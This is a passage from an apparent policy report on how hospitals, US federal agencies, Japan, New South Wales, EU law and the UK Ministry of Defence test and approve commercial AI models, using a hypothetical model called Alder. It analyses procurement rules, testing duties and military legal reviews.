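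An English hospital that subscribed to Alder's assistant should probably assess it under DCB0160, because letters about patients are part of their care. But a developer that sells an office product may not think of itself as a maker of health software, and may have no DCB0129 report to share. The hospital's safety officer would then have to build the safety argument from public documents and the hospital's own trials. A good officer would ask early on what else doctors might use the assistant for, particularly checking drug interactions.

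### Chat tools in the Veterans Affairs hospitals

The Veterans Health Administration, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, is a real counterpart to the Alder hospital. It runs the country's largest integrated health system and lets staff use two general-purpose chat tools, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and the department's own VA GPT, with patients' health information.

The department's inspector general reported in January 2026 that the health administration had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. Two AI officials had guided the technology's use in health care through an informal collaboration. They had not coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety, the administration's office for such risks, when they authorised the chat tools for clinical use. The inspector general considered this serious enough to publish in a preliminary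 memorandum before completing the full review.

Unlike the managers in the Alder example, these officials knew that clinicians would use the tools for patient care and approved that use. They could have made a safety assessment part of that decision, and the organisation already had specialists who could have carried it out. Device law did not require an assessment, because a general-purpose chat tool does not become a device when a hospital allows doctors to use it. Without a way to collect reports, the administration would also struggle to notice if doctors in different cities were receiving the same wrong answer.

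### Tools that a hospital builds for itself

A hospital may prefer to make its own tool. Suppose the Alder hospital accepts that its doctors want help with drug interactions, and its IT department connects the model to the hospital's list of medicines, writes instructions and offers the result to every ward. The hospital has given the software a medical purpose, so it is making a medical device.

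In the EU, Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation exempts health institutions from most of the regulation for devices that they make and use only on their own premises. The hospital needs no notified body and no CE mark, but the device must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements. The hospital must also:

- make and use the device under an appropriate quality management system
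- document its design, manufacture and performance, and publish a declaration about it
- review experience from clinical use and correct problems
- justify that no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance

The hospital may not make the checker on an industrial scale or transfer it to another legal entity, such as the hospital in the next town.

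The exemption replaces an outside assessment with the hospital's own. This suits a physics department that adapts radiotherapy equipment it understands thoroughly, but it is less suitable for a tool built on Alder. The hospital can document its instructions and test the checker on its own patients' records, but it cannot document how the developer trained the model and may be unable to stop the developer from replacing that model.

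The AI Act might add nothing here, because an in-house device needs no third-party assessment and so would not be high-risk under the Act's product route. Only the hospital would then have to judge whether its checker is safe.

The hospital may not be able to rely on the exemption for long. If the integrator gets its own interaction checker certified, and that product meets the needs of the hospital's patients, the hospital can no longer justify using the one it built.

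## Testing when civilian agencies buy and first use a model

US federal agencies must test some commercial AI before they use it, regardless of who made it or what purpose the seller states. This requirement comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), governs how agencies use AI, and its companion, M-25-22, governs how they buy it. Both memoranda bind agencies, not companies. The General Services Administration (GSA) is trying to set requirements for companies through its AI contract clause.

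A memorandum is weaker than a statute. OMB can replace one without Congress, as it did in April 2025 when it issued M-25-21 in place of the Biden administration's version. M-25-21 also creates no rights for the public, so if an agency skipped a test and wrongly refused someone's benefit claim, that person could not sue under it. OMB checks compliance through periodic reviews and the lists of AI uses that most agencies must publish each year.

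### Which uses count as high-impact

The testing duty applies only to high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The definition also covers effects on critical infrastructure and on sensitive government property or information.

OMB lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact if the AI is a principal basis for an agency's actions. They include deciding claims for critical federal benefits, detecting benefit fraud, diagnosing or treating patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing asylum seekers and making decisions about federal employees' pay or dismissal. The list also includes machine translation that directly informs an agency's decision.

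The category depends on what the agency does with the product, not on the seller's stated purpose. This approach suits general-purpose models much better than device law does. M-25-21 would not require a federal hospital to test Alder's chat assistant if the hospital bought it for letters and minutes. It would require testing once the hospital's doctors relied on the assistant to choose treatments, even though the developer had never offered it for medical use.

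Having a human reviewer does not by itself take a use out of the category, but an agency could still dispute whether the model's output is a "principal basis" for the decision. An American benefits agency that uses claims software built on Alder might argue that the draft recommendation is one input among several and that the case officer decides. Whether that is true depends on how often officers depart from the draft, which the agency could measure. To rebut the presumption, an official must explain the reasons in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, a senior official every agency must appoint, and the agency must publish a summary.

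### What an agency must do before first use

For each high-impact use, M-25-21 requires the agency to test the AI before deploying it and plan how to reduce the risks. The tests should reflect "expected real-world outcomes". This requirement goes further than the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment, which an agency can complete without running the software. But M-25-21 sets no error rate, sample size or method, so one agency might test the AI on several thousand old cases and another on a few dozen.

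The agency must also write an impact assessment before deployment. It covers the purpose and expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessing the AI. Someone in the agency who did not work on the project reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The signature may be the most useful part, because it gives that official a reason to ask whether the tests were good enough.

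Other minimum practices continue after launch. The agency has to monitor the AI, train the staff who use it, make sure people can intervene, offer those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices, and they must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. The Veterans Affairs inspector general criticized that department's chat tools in January, three months before the deadline. The criticism describes how a large agency was managing the risks at that point, but it doesn't show that the department missed the deadline.

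### Testing a model that the agency can't inspect

M-25-21 requires an agency to test Alder even if it can't see the model's weights or training data. The memo's two examples of how to do this are sending questions to the service and observing the answers, or giving the seller test data and getting the results back.

With the first method, the agency controls the questions and the marking. It can run old claims through the finished software, with the integrator's instructions and the benefit rules in place, and compare its recommendations with what experienced officers decided.

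The agency also knows which groups to look at. Suppose it draws 1,000 old claims at random, and 40 of them come from people with irregular earnings. The software gets 3% of all the claims wrong, but it gets four of those 40, or 10%, wrong. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the group's true error rate runs from about 3% to 24%, so the agency can't be confident that the rate is higher for this group than for other claimants. But the agency can pull 400 claims from people with irregular earnings from its files. If the software gets 40 of them wrong, the interval narrows to between about 7% and 13%, well above the 3% overall rate. A seller without those files could not run this test and might not think to.

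The second method suits an agency with few technical staff, but the seller sees the questions, could adjust the product to them, and reports its own score. M-25-21 separately recommends that agencies check whether vendors have trained their systems on the test data. An agency could guard against this by sending the seller half of the old claims and withholding the rest. A much better score on the half the seller saw would suggest that the seller had tuned the product to the test.

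The agency can't learn from either method how the developer trained the model, although the impact assessment is supposed to include a summary of the training data.

### Pilots, waivers and national security systems

M-25-21 exempts pilot programmes from its minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt in and out where possible. Some exemption is necessary because a small trial is often the best test available. But M-25-21 does not define "limited", and a trial on live claims affects real claimants before anyone has shown that the software works.

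The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical agency operations, and cannot delegate the decision. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. It must also publish a summary of its waivers or state publicly that it has none. Readers can therefore count an agency's waivers, but they can learn little from a low count about how well the agency tests, because M-25-21 does not require it to publish test results or impact assessments.

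The same officer is responsible for promoting AI in the agency. An official judged partly by how quickly staff adopt new tools is not an ideal person to decide when the agency can skip a test.

M-25-21 does not cover AI that agencies use as a component of a national security system, and its minimum practices do not apply to the intelligence agencies. The Defense Department is not wholly excluded, so the minimum practices would apply if it used a model on an ordinary office network to help decide which civilian employees to promote.

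### What agencies should do before they sign

M-25-21 sets the deadline for testing at an agency's first use of a model rather than when it signs the contract, so an agency could comply and still test too late to get its money back. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, covers the earlier purchasing stage. It applies to purchases for which agencies invited bids from about October 2025.

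Under M-25-22, an agency that expects a high-impact use should tell bidders so and ask for the information it will need to comply with M-25-21. Before awarding the contract, it should test the proposed products, as far as is practical, to learn what they can and can't do. The contract should let the agency keep monitoring and testing the product, and should require the seller to give notice before adding new AI features.

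How much an agency must test before buying under the phrase "as far as practicable" depends on how it buys. An agency that runs a competition for claims software can give three bidders the same 200 old claims and compare the results. An agency that orders Alder's assistant from a government-wide price list may have no competition to run and only a rough idea of what staff will do with it. It loses less by leaving testing until after the order if it pays by use and has no minimum purchase, because it can test the assistant before staff use it and stop buying if the results are bad.

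The Federation of American Scientists reports that AI guidance, added to ordinary procurement rules, made it hard for agencies and vendors to tell when in a purchase they should assess risks and impacts. It makes sense to test twice. A short test before award can rule out a bad product before the agency commits to buying it. But the product offered at that stage is rarely the one staff will use, so the fuller test has to wait until the integrator has connected it to the agency's records and written its final instructions.

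### How GSA's contract clause changed

GSA first published its AI clause on 6 March 2026 as a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts for commercial products. After industry asked for more time, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and left the clause out of that round of updates to the Schedule, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

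The March draft gave the government the right to use its own benchmarks, at any time, to test the product as deployed and configured for government users. The seller had to provide tools for running the tests automatically. The government could share the results but did not have to disclose its questions or methods.

Like the government's classified cyber tests, secret benchmarks are hard to game, but they also make it hard for the seller to contest a bad result. The draft let the government suspend a product until the seller had dealt with its "performance issues". Using secret tests this way is tolerable when the questions concern benefit rules, which have right answers. It is more worrying when the government tests for "unsolicited ideological content", as the draft also allowed, because officials could suspend a product over answers they disliked without showing anyone the questions.

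The draft required sellers to report any confirmed or suspected incident within 72 hours of discovering it and then send daily updates. It took its definition of an incident from federal information security law, so this duty covered a break-in or a data leak but not claims software that had begun to misread the rule on part-time earnings. That problem would have fallen under the draft's seven-day duty to report material changes.

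The provision that mattered most to integrators made the seller responsible for the conduct of any "service provider", meaning a company outside the contract that provides, operates or licenses the AI. If Alder's developer broke the clause, the integrator would be responsible. The seller also had to give the agency, on request, any existing documentation it needed for its impact assessment under M-25-21.

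On 17 June GSA issued a revised draft covering only large language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the draft gave sellers a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties, a cap on their liability for decommissioning costs, and written notice with a chance to fix problems before termination for cause. But Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that sellers still had to pass the duties down the whole supply chain to developers who might have no contract with the government.

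That drew more objections over the summer. BSA, a software industry group, wanted the clause limited to developers because companies that only provide access to a model probably could not comply. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, called the duties passed down to developers of open-weight models unworkable. Nvidia argued that obligations should depend on who handles government data rather than who made the model, according to Will.

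GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument in the version it issued at the end of September. The clause now covers only subcontractors that handle government data. Sellers must use "best efforts" to vet these subcontractors and must show compliance with records of their own checks and written attestations from the subcontractors, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Sellers must report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours.

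According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the government kept its right to run automated benchmarks on the product as its staff use it, but the seller now also has only a best-efforts duty to provide the tools. Before replacing a model, the seller must make reasonable efforts to let the government try the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version.

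The clause is a class deviation, which lets GSA depart from its regulations before formally amending them. GSA scheduled the clause's addition to the Multiple Award Schedule for 6 November, and a formal rulemaking with another comment period is to follow. Writing about the first draft in April, Bradley (2026) expected existing sellers to have 60 days to accept the clause or risk losing their contracts. If GSA kept to its schedule and allowed 60 days, those sellers have until about 5 January. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that some of those who had commented on the drafts welcomed the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

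### A small firm that licenses its model

Suppose a firm of twelve people sells federal agencies a tool that summarises long documents. The tool runs on Alder, which the firm accesses online under the developer's standard terms. The firm is too small a customer to negotiate different ones.

The clause applies to the firm because the final version expressly covers document tools in which a language model is a material feature. M-25-22 may not apply to the same purchase, because the statutory definition of an AI system it uses excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, and a summarising tool might count as one.

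Under the March draft, the firm would have been in breach if Alder's developer had kept an agency's documents longer than the contract allowed, even though the firm could not check. Under the final clause, the firm must pass the duties on to the developer, vet the developer as well as it can and collect an attestation. That is fairer to the firm, but an attestation is only the developer's word. The developer could also refuse to sign, since it has little reason to change its standard terms for a twelve-person customer. The firm would then have to find another model or stop selling to the government.

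Suppose the agency uses its right to test and wants to run 20,000 documents through the tool overnight. The firm pays the developer for each document, and its licence may limit how many it can send. The clause takes precedence over the firm's own terms of service, but it can't change the firm's licence with a developer that hasn't agreed to the clause. If the test goes ahead and shows that the summaries often omit deadlines from legal notices, the firm can rewrite its instructions to Alder or split long documents differently, but it can't retrain the model. The test would have given the government useful information, but the company bound by the contract might be able to fix only part of the problem.

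The firm also doesn't decide when the developer retires a version of Alder. The clause therefore requires the firm only to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the replacement as soon as it becomes available. The agency could get much less than 30 days to test the replacement.

The firm could avoid much of this by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own servers. The model's developer would then handle no government data, so it would apparently not count as a subcontractor. The clause's restrictions on foreign control would still apply, because GSA exempted only models whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. Running the model this way protects the agency's documents well, but it is worse for safety testing, because the company that trained the model and knows most about it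 would have no obligations to the government. Nvidia's principle makes sense for a clause about safeguarding data, but the developer has the evaluation results.

### Check sheets in Japan and assessments in New South Wales

Japan builds more of the assessment into the purchase. In 2025 its Digital Agency, which leads the government's digital policy, issued a guideline on buying and using generative AI, and it revised the guideline in 2026. Officials fill in check sheets when they plan a purchase and when they draft the contract, so that concerns such as wrong answers become requirements for bidders. The ministry then verifies the system before releasing it to users.

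Another sheet screens for high-risk uses. It covers who will use the system, what work it supports, whether it learns from confidential or personal information, and whether an official reviews the output before anyone acts on it. Each ministry's chief AI officer refers likely high-risk cases to an expert advisory board. The guideline binds ministries and affects sellers only through the contract.

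The Australian state of New South Wales has required its agencies to assess their AI projects since 2022. Officials answer questions about possible harm, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, and rate the risks without and with the safeguards they propose. If a serious risk remains, the project goes to a state review committee.

The 2022 version excused agencies from the assessment if they used a widely available commercial product as its maker intended and did not customise it. This avoided requiring a risk assessment for every spelling checker, but a chat assistant is also a widely available commercial product. Under that wording, the Alder hospital could have subscribed to one without an assessment, and would have needed an assessment only when its doctors began to use the assistant for something its developer had not intended.

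In both places, officials could complete much of the paperwork without asking the model a single question, so the Japanese verification step and the American pre-deployment test are valuable additions. Japan and New South Wales otherwise have the better design because they send the riskiest projects to people outside the agency, whereas the American reviewer works for the agency that wants the product.

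### Whether the buyer is the right tester

The agency knows the use best, holds the old cases, and can decide not to deploy the product. A duty on the buyer to test also applies when the seller has disclaimed the use, whereas device law then leaves nobody responsible.

Many agencies lack the staff to test models properly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in July 2025 that generative AI uses at the agencies it studied had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Officials also described difficulty getting enough technical resources and money. A team that could properly examine 32 uses would have been overwhelmed by 282. Someone will probably try a few dozen questions on the model, and an official will approve it without a thorough test.

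Agencies would have less testing to do if they shared their results. M-25-21 already tells them to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance and, where possible, to streamline approvals for closely related uses. If ten agencies buy the same document tool, one can measure how often it omits a deadline and share the result with the others. Each would still have to test the tool on its own forms and with its own claimants, but that is a much smaller job. None of these agencies should attempt CAISI's tests for weapons and hacking risks.

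An agency can test how a model handles ordinary cases without access to its weights. For example, to find out whether claims software treats people with irregular earnings fairly, the agency needs only the software and the claims. Access matters more for failures that ordinary cases rarely trigger, and the agency has to rely on the developer's tests for those.

Contractors also warn that burdensome terms will drive companies out of the government market. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) made that argument in April on behalf of companies that sell through GSA. Those companies have an interest in lighter terms, and the largest developers have not left the market. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced new GSA deals in the weeks around the final clause's release. The warning is more plausible for the twelve-person firm, which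 has no legal department and can't make Alder's developer sign anything.

But most of the objections to the drafts concerned data ownership, intellectual property, open-source components and duties for companies further up the supply chain. The government's right to test has stayed in the drafts since March with only modest changes. If small sellers do leave, the paperwork will probably be the reason, and GSA could reduce it without giving up any testing. For example, it could collect one attestation from each major developer and let every integrator rely on it.

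A harder problem is that the agency often wants the product to pass. M-25-21 itself urges agencies to adopt AI quickly and remove bureaucratic obstacles. By the time officials run the pre-deployment test, they may have spent a year on the purchase and promised savings. An outside committee like the one in New South Wales would be slower, but its members would have less to lose by reporting that the software doesn't work.

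## The military exclusion in EU law and the duties that remain on armed forces

An armed force in the EU that adopts Alder only for military work has no duties under the AI Act, which excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Alder's developer keeps its duties because it also sells the model to civilians. But EU law does not require anyone to test the tool the analysts use. Any such duty must come from a 1977 treaty on new weapons or from the rules a defence ministry sets for itself.

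### How the exclusion works

Article 2(3) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act contains the military exclusion. Under it, the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law and does not affect member states' powers over national security. The Act also does not apply to AI systems to the extent that they are sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Systems that have not been sold or put into service in the Union are excluded too if their output is used there exclusively for those purposes. An example would be a contractor's tool that runs in Texas and sends reports to a European army.

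The words "where and in so far" attach the exclusion to an activity rather than a product, so the same system can be outside the Act when an army uses it and inside when a hospital does. The exclusion applies "with or without modification", so the army doesn't have to customise the system, and "regardless of the type of entity", so it also covers a private contractor working for the army. For the same reason, an army isn't exempt in everything it does. Using claims software to decide veterans' disability pensions, for example, would be hard to describe as a military purpose.

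The most restrictive word in the article's military exclusion is "exclusively", which is missing from the explanation in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*. Suppose a navy runs one search of shipping data for both hostile vessels and drug smugglers. The recital excludes systems "if, and insofar as" they serve military purposes, so a lawyer might argue that the military part of the search is excluded even if the rest is not. Under the article, the Act applies because the search is not exclusively military. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, so the stricter reading should prevail.

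Article 2 does not define a military purpose. While the Act was still a draft, ECNL (2022), a European centre for non-profit law, asked whether the term would cover peacekeeping, crisis management and other work without lethal force. The recital partly answers this by tying the exclusion to the EU's common defence policy, which includes peacekeeping. But it lists humanitarian work among the purposes that bring a military system back under the Act. If an army used its planning tool to deliver food after a flood, the Act would therefore seem to cover that use, although few of the Act's duties would apply.

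### Three ways a system can reach an army

Suppose first that the army subscribes to Alder's chat assistant, the same product that the hospital uses. Under recital 24, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes falls within the Act, and its provider must comply. The army's military use stays outside the Act, so even after the high-risk rules take effect, the army won't have to appoint trained overseers or assess the effects on people's rights. The provider will have met the civilian rules, but any assessment of the product will have covered civilian uses.

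The words "in so far" in the article exclude only a system's military use from the Act, so a developer cannot escape the Act by finding one military customer. The recital's last sentence, read alone, would allow that, because under it a civilian system used for military purposes "should not fall within the scope" of the Act.

In the Alder example, by contrast, the force's contractor builds the analysts' tool around a copy of the weights and supplies it only to armed forces. The tool is a separate AI system with an exclusively military purpose, so the Act doesn't apply to it, even if the contractor changed little more than the instructions. If the contractor also offered the tool to border police, the tool would have a mixed purpose and the contractor would have to comply with the Act.

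If the army lends the tool to the police for three weeks to identify people likely to commit violence at a summit, Recital 24 applies, because it covers temporary use. It makes whoever uses the system for the new purpose responsible for compliance, unless the system already complies. Once the conformity assessment rules apply in December 2027, the police would then need an assessment for a tool whose training data and test records they may lack the clearance to see. Until that date, they would mainly have to respect the Act's prohibitions, including its ban on predicting crime solely from profiling.

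Critics consider this too late to start checking. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, that by this stage regulators can't fully examine how developers collected the data or what they assumed. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, disputed that military AI is ungoverned, citing procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice. Those standards may well be demanding, but an army tests against a military requirement and would have little reason to measure how often the tool mistakes a protester for a threat.

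### Whether the exclusion covers models

The contractor's tool is a system and Alder's weights are a model, a difference that could decide whether a developer's duties still apply after a military sale. Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers of both AI systems and general-purpose models. The exclusions for scientific research and for work before release also refer to both, but the military exclusion mentions only systems. Since a model is not a system on its own, the natural reading is that the military exclusion does not cover models. On that reading, the developer of a model with systemic risk would still have to test it under Chapter V, whoever the customer was.

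Alder's developer would keep its duties even if the exclusion covered models, because it sells Alder to everyone and so does not supply it exclusively for military purposes. The contractor could probably also request the documentation that developers owe to companies building on their models, because that duty falls on the developer. But the documentation would not show how well Alder ranks intelligence reports.

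Whether Chapter V applies matters more for a model that a company trains only for armed forces. The Act's wording favours applying it, but the limits of the EU's powers weigh against doing so. The opening words of Article 2(3) restrict the whole Act, including Chapter V, and reflect Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. To enforce Chapter V, the Commission can demand information about a model, evaluate it and order its recall. If the Commission used these powers on a model that a government had commissioned for its own classified network, it would be hard to argue that the state's powers over national security were unaffected.

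*First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) explains that the final text follows the position of the Council, which represents national governments and wanted a stronger exclusion. Those governments are unlikely to have meant to let the Commission inspect their military models, so the exclusion's failure to mention models may be an oversight. The analysis also points out that the Act can still affect defence despite the exclusion.

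In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice confined the national security exception to purely governmental activity. If a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law covers, EU law applies. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the AI Act may conflict with this ruling because it excludes private suppliers as well. On that view, a company that sells a model to an army should keep its duties under the Act.

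That seems to stretch the ruling rather far. The Court was deciding when states can escape EU rules that would otherwise apply, which does not mean that the EU must regulate every private supplier it could. Whether EU rules cover a model trained solely for an army therefore remains an open question.

### National security and public security

The Act does apply to public security, which includes most police work, but the boundary with national security is hard to find. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court defined national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against terrorism. EU law describes public security in very similar terms, but the Court distinguishes the two by the nature and seriousness of the threat. Vogiatzoglou reads the ruling to mean that a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable,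 while a threat to public security is general and permanent.

A supplier can't easily apply that test when it sells a product. Suppose an intelligence service and a police force use the same Alder-based tool on the same travel records, the service to find people planning a bombing and the police to find gun smugglers. If the smugglers turn out to be supplying the bombers, the purpose of the police search may change during the investigation.

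Vogiatzoglou expects companies that serve both kinds of customer to develop one version that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. They could also sell a single compliant version to both, since recital 24 lets security services use such products. That would often be cheaper, and the supplier would not have to guess where the boundary lies. However, member states have no common definition of national security, and an authority that wants fewer checks has a reason to define it broadly. Relabelling a police project as national security would not necessarily free the authority from data protection law, which can still apply if private companies first collected the data.

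### The duty to review new weapons

Beyond the AI Act, the rules an armed force follows are hard to find. Schwab and colleagues left defence out of their survey of twenty jurisdictions and noted that governments often regulate it through unpublished documents. An outsider who finds no published rule therefore can't tell whether an unpublished one exists.

One public and binding duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including the UK and every EU member. The United States is not a party, but it reviews weapons as a matter of policy.

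A state that buys a commercial product can't leave this review to the seller. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that the state must reach its own conclusion, even if an ally has already approved the same equipment. Sellers may exaggerate, and the state may combine the product with other equipment in ways the seller didn't consider. The duty begins when the state considers buying the product. The state must also review the product before it enters service, but this check can be shorter if an earlier review went well.

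Article 36 binds only states, so Alder's developer has no duty under it. No state has to review Alder while the developer is training it for the open market. A state's duty can arise only when its defence ministry starts to consider the model for military work.

Compliance appears poor. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than twenty countries were known to conduct such reviews. States that conduct them usually keep the results secret, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the reviews are.

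### Whether a language model is a means of warfare

Alder may be a "means" of warfare even though it is not a weapon. Lawyers commonly use this term for other equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability. Buchan applies the definition to three systems that Israel has used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Human officers make the final decisions, but Buchan still considers all three to be means of warfare because they inform targeting. By the same reasoning, software that only maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate does not need a review.

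A state would not have to review Alder if staff used it only to write minutes or draft supply schedules, but would if the model proposed targets. The analysts' use of it to summarise and rank intelligence falls somewhere in between. A summary of a neighbouring country's election has no direct effect on an attack, but a ranked list of reported enemy positions might determine what the artillery hits. Since analysts could produce both with the same tool, the state should consider every expected use when deciding whether to review it.

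Not every state would accept this reading. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review a separate decision aid. A 2022 post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog notes that debates about military AI focus on weapons and often overlook decision aids. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that a legal review is not enough for such tools and armed forces should consider the law throughout a tool's life.

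Buchan would require a new review after a material change, but does not think Article 36 requires continuous review. British policy expressly counts a change in how a force uses a system as a material change. Britain would therefore have to conduct a new review if the analysts began to use their frozen copy of Alder to propose targets.

### What the legal reviewer needs from a test

Article 36 requires a legal judgement and prescribes no experiment or error rate. But the lawyers can't reach that judgement without knowing how the equipment behaves. Buchan gives the example of an armed, self-driving vehicle that can tell combatants from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse otherwise. The reviewer could approve it if commanders must use it only in the circumstances where it works.

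A reviewer who doesn't know where the army will use a tool can misjudge its test results. Suppose a contractor reports that its Alder-based tool flags 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 2% of civilians. In a district of 100,000 adults, 1,000 of them fighters, the tool would flag 950 fighters and 1,980 civilians, so about two-thirds of those flagged would be civilians. At a base with 1,000 fighters and 1,000 civilians, it would flag 950 fighters and 20 civilians. The law of armed conflict requires attacks to be directed at military objectives, and relying on the district list would make that rule much harder to follow. The reviewer might therefore require independent evidence for every name, or prohibit the tool's use in the district.

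Even an excellent record may not be enough. Buchan warns that without a technical explanation of why a system gets the right answers, its success may be "more luck than judgement" and may not last in unfamiliar surroundings. A contractor would struggle to explain this about a model that another company trained. If the contractor can't satisfy the reviewer, the state may have to restrict the tool to defensive uses, keep it under direct human control or reject it.

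### Who produces the evidence in the UK

The UK is outside the EU, so the AI Act does not bind its Ministry of Defence, but the ministry has published detailed rules of its own. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is a directive to the ministry's staff and affects suppliers mainly through their contracts. Version 1.1 dates from November 2024, and the ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review is now due.

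The directive covers tools that support military decisions and analyse intelligence, but exempts common office software if the material it produces poses little risk. An officer's use of Alder's chat assistant to write minutes is therefore outside its scope. If the officer starts pasting in intelligence reports, the exemption should no longer apply, but, as at the hospital, someone has to notice that the use has changed.

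Under JSP 936, the ministry must have as much confidence in AI that it buys as in AI that it builds. The buying team must require the supplier to demonstrate its competence. A supplier that uses another company's software must also make a compelling case that the software doesn't undermine confidence in the finished product. So the contractor would have to make the safety case for the analysts' tool, including the part that Alder's developer made. If the evidence is insufficient, the ministry's team may have to arrange further checks itself.

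Testing must cover all the conditions the tool is intended for, including realistic extreme cases, and must show that the tool behaves safely when inputs fall outside them. For the analysts' tool, such inputs might include reports in an unfamiliar dialect or documents an enemy planted to mislead it. If the ministry can't obtain enough assurance for the risk involved, it must not adopt the AI.

The directive requires someone to establish and document the provenance of all the data used to train and test a model, including data from third parties. This looks nearly impossible for a commercial language model. The contractor can't trace the text used to train Alder, and even the developer may not be able to trace all of it. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude most of the models the ministry now wants. But the directive lets teams depart from requirements they can't meet if they assess and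 manage the added risk, and its cover note describes the rules as in many ways an "aiming point". That flexibility is probably unavoidable, but it makes the directive less demanding than it first appears.

### Who accepts the risk in the UK

Before Britain's Ministry of Defence reuses an existing model, the person responsible for the risk must have enough information about the model's known errors and weaknesses to understand the danger. Each major defence organisation also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. When a tool moves from development into operational use, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. If the AI comes from abroad, the officer or a delegate must also be satisfied that it meets British policy.

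The level of approval depends on the risk:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The defence organisation concerned |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the ministry's investment committee |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, or exceptionally ministers |

This makes clear who is responsible for a decision, but the rating depends on the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose a team rates a targeting tool as moderate because an analyst will check every suggestion. The project then stays with the organisation that wants the tool, even if nobody has tested whether analysts catch its mistakes when they have 30 seconds for each suggestion. The directive gives special attention to AI used in physical attacks, which may prevent the worst cases.

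Buyers may also lack a contractual right to the evidence they need. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) finds that the UK Ministry of Defence's standard contract terms were designed for patents and technical documents and do not cover model weights, training data or evaluation datasets. Since April 2026 the ministry has routed AI purchases through a process meant to take three months. Previously, it took an average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million. The old process was too slow for AI, but three months gives a contractor little time to assemble a safety case about another company's model.

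The ministry has started to build its own testing capacity. Its pilot AI Model Arena evaluates models before purchase in realistic military scenarios, including some in which an adversary tries to mislead them. CSIS wants the ministry to make the pilot permanent and enable it to test at the necessary levels of secrecy.

*Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, a June 2026 letter from the leaders of the UK Ministry of Defence, makes this more urgent. The leaders aim to offer the most advanced models at every level of classification as soon as possible. They also plan to explore ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task" with the AI Security Institute.

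"Any task" is a broad promise. A central team could test Alder once for weaknesses that matter to all its military users, such as how easily a planted document can mislead it, but each unit would still have to test its own tool.

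## How the United States tests commercial models for military and intelligence use

US law requires the Defense Department to assess its most widely used AI systems by January 2028, but the department's strategy is to get new commercial models to military staff within 30 days of release. Neither Congress nor the President has named an office that must test each model before staff use it. An American force like the one that runs Alder on a closed network could therefore start using the model after a security check, before anyone has measured how often it misreads intelligence reports.

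The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, and many official documents now use that name.

### What Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess

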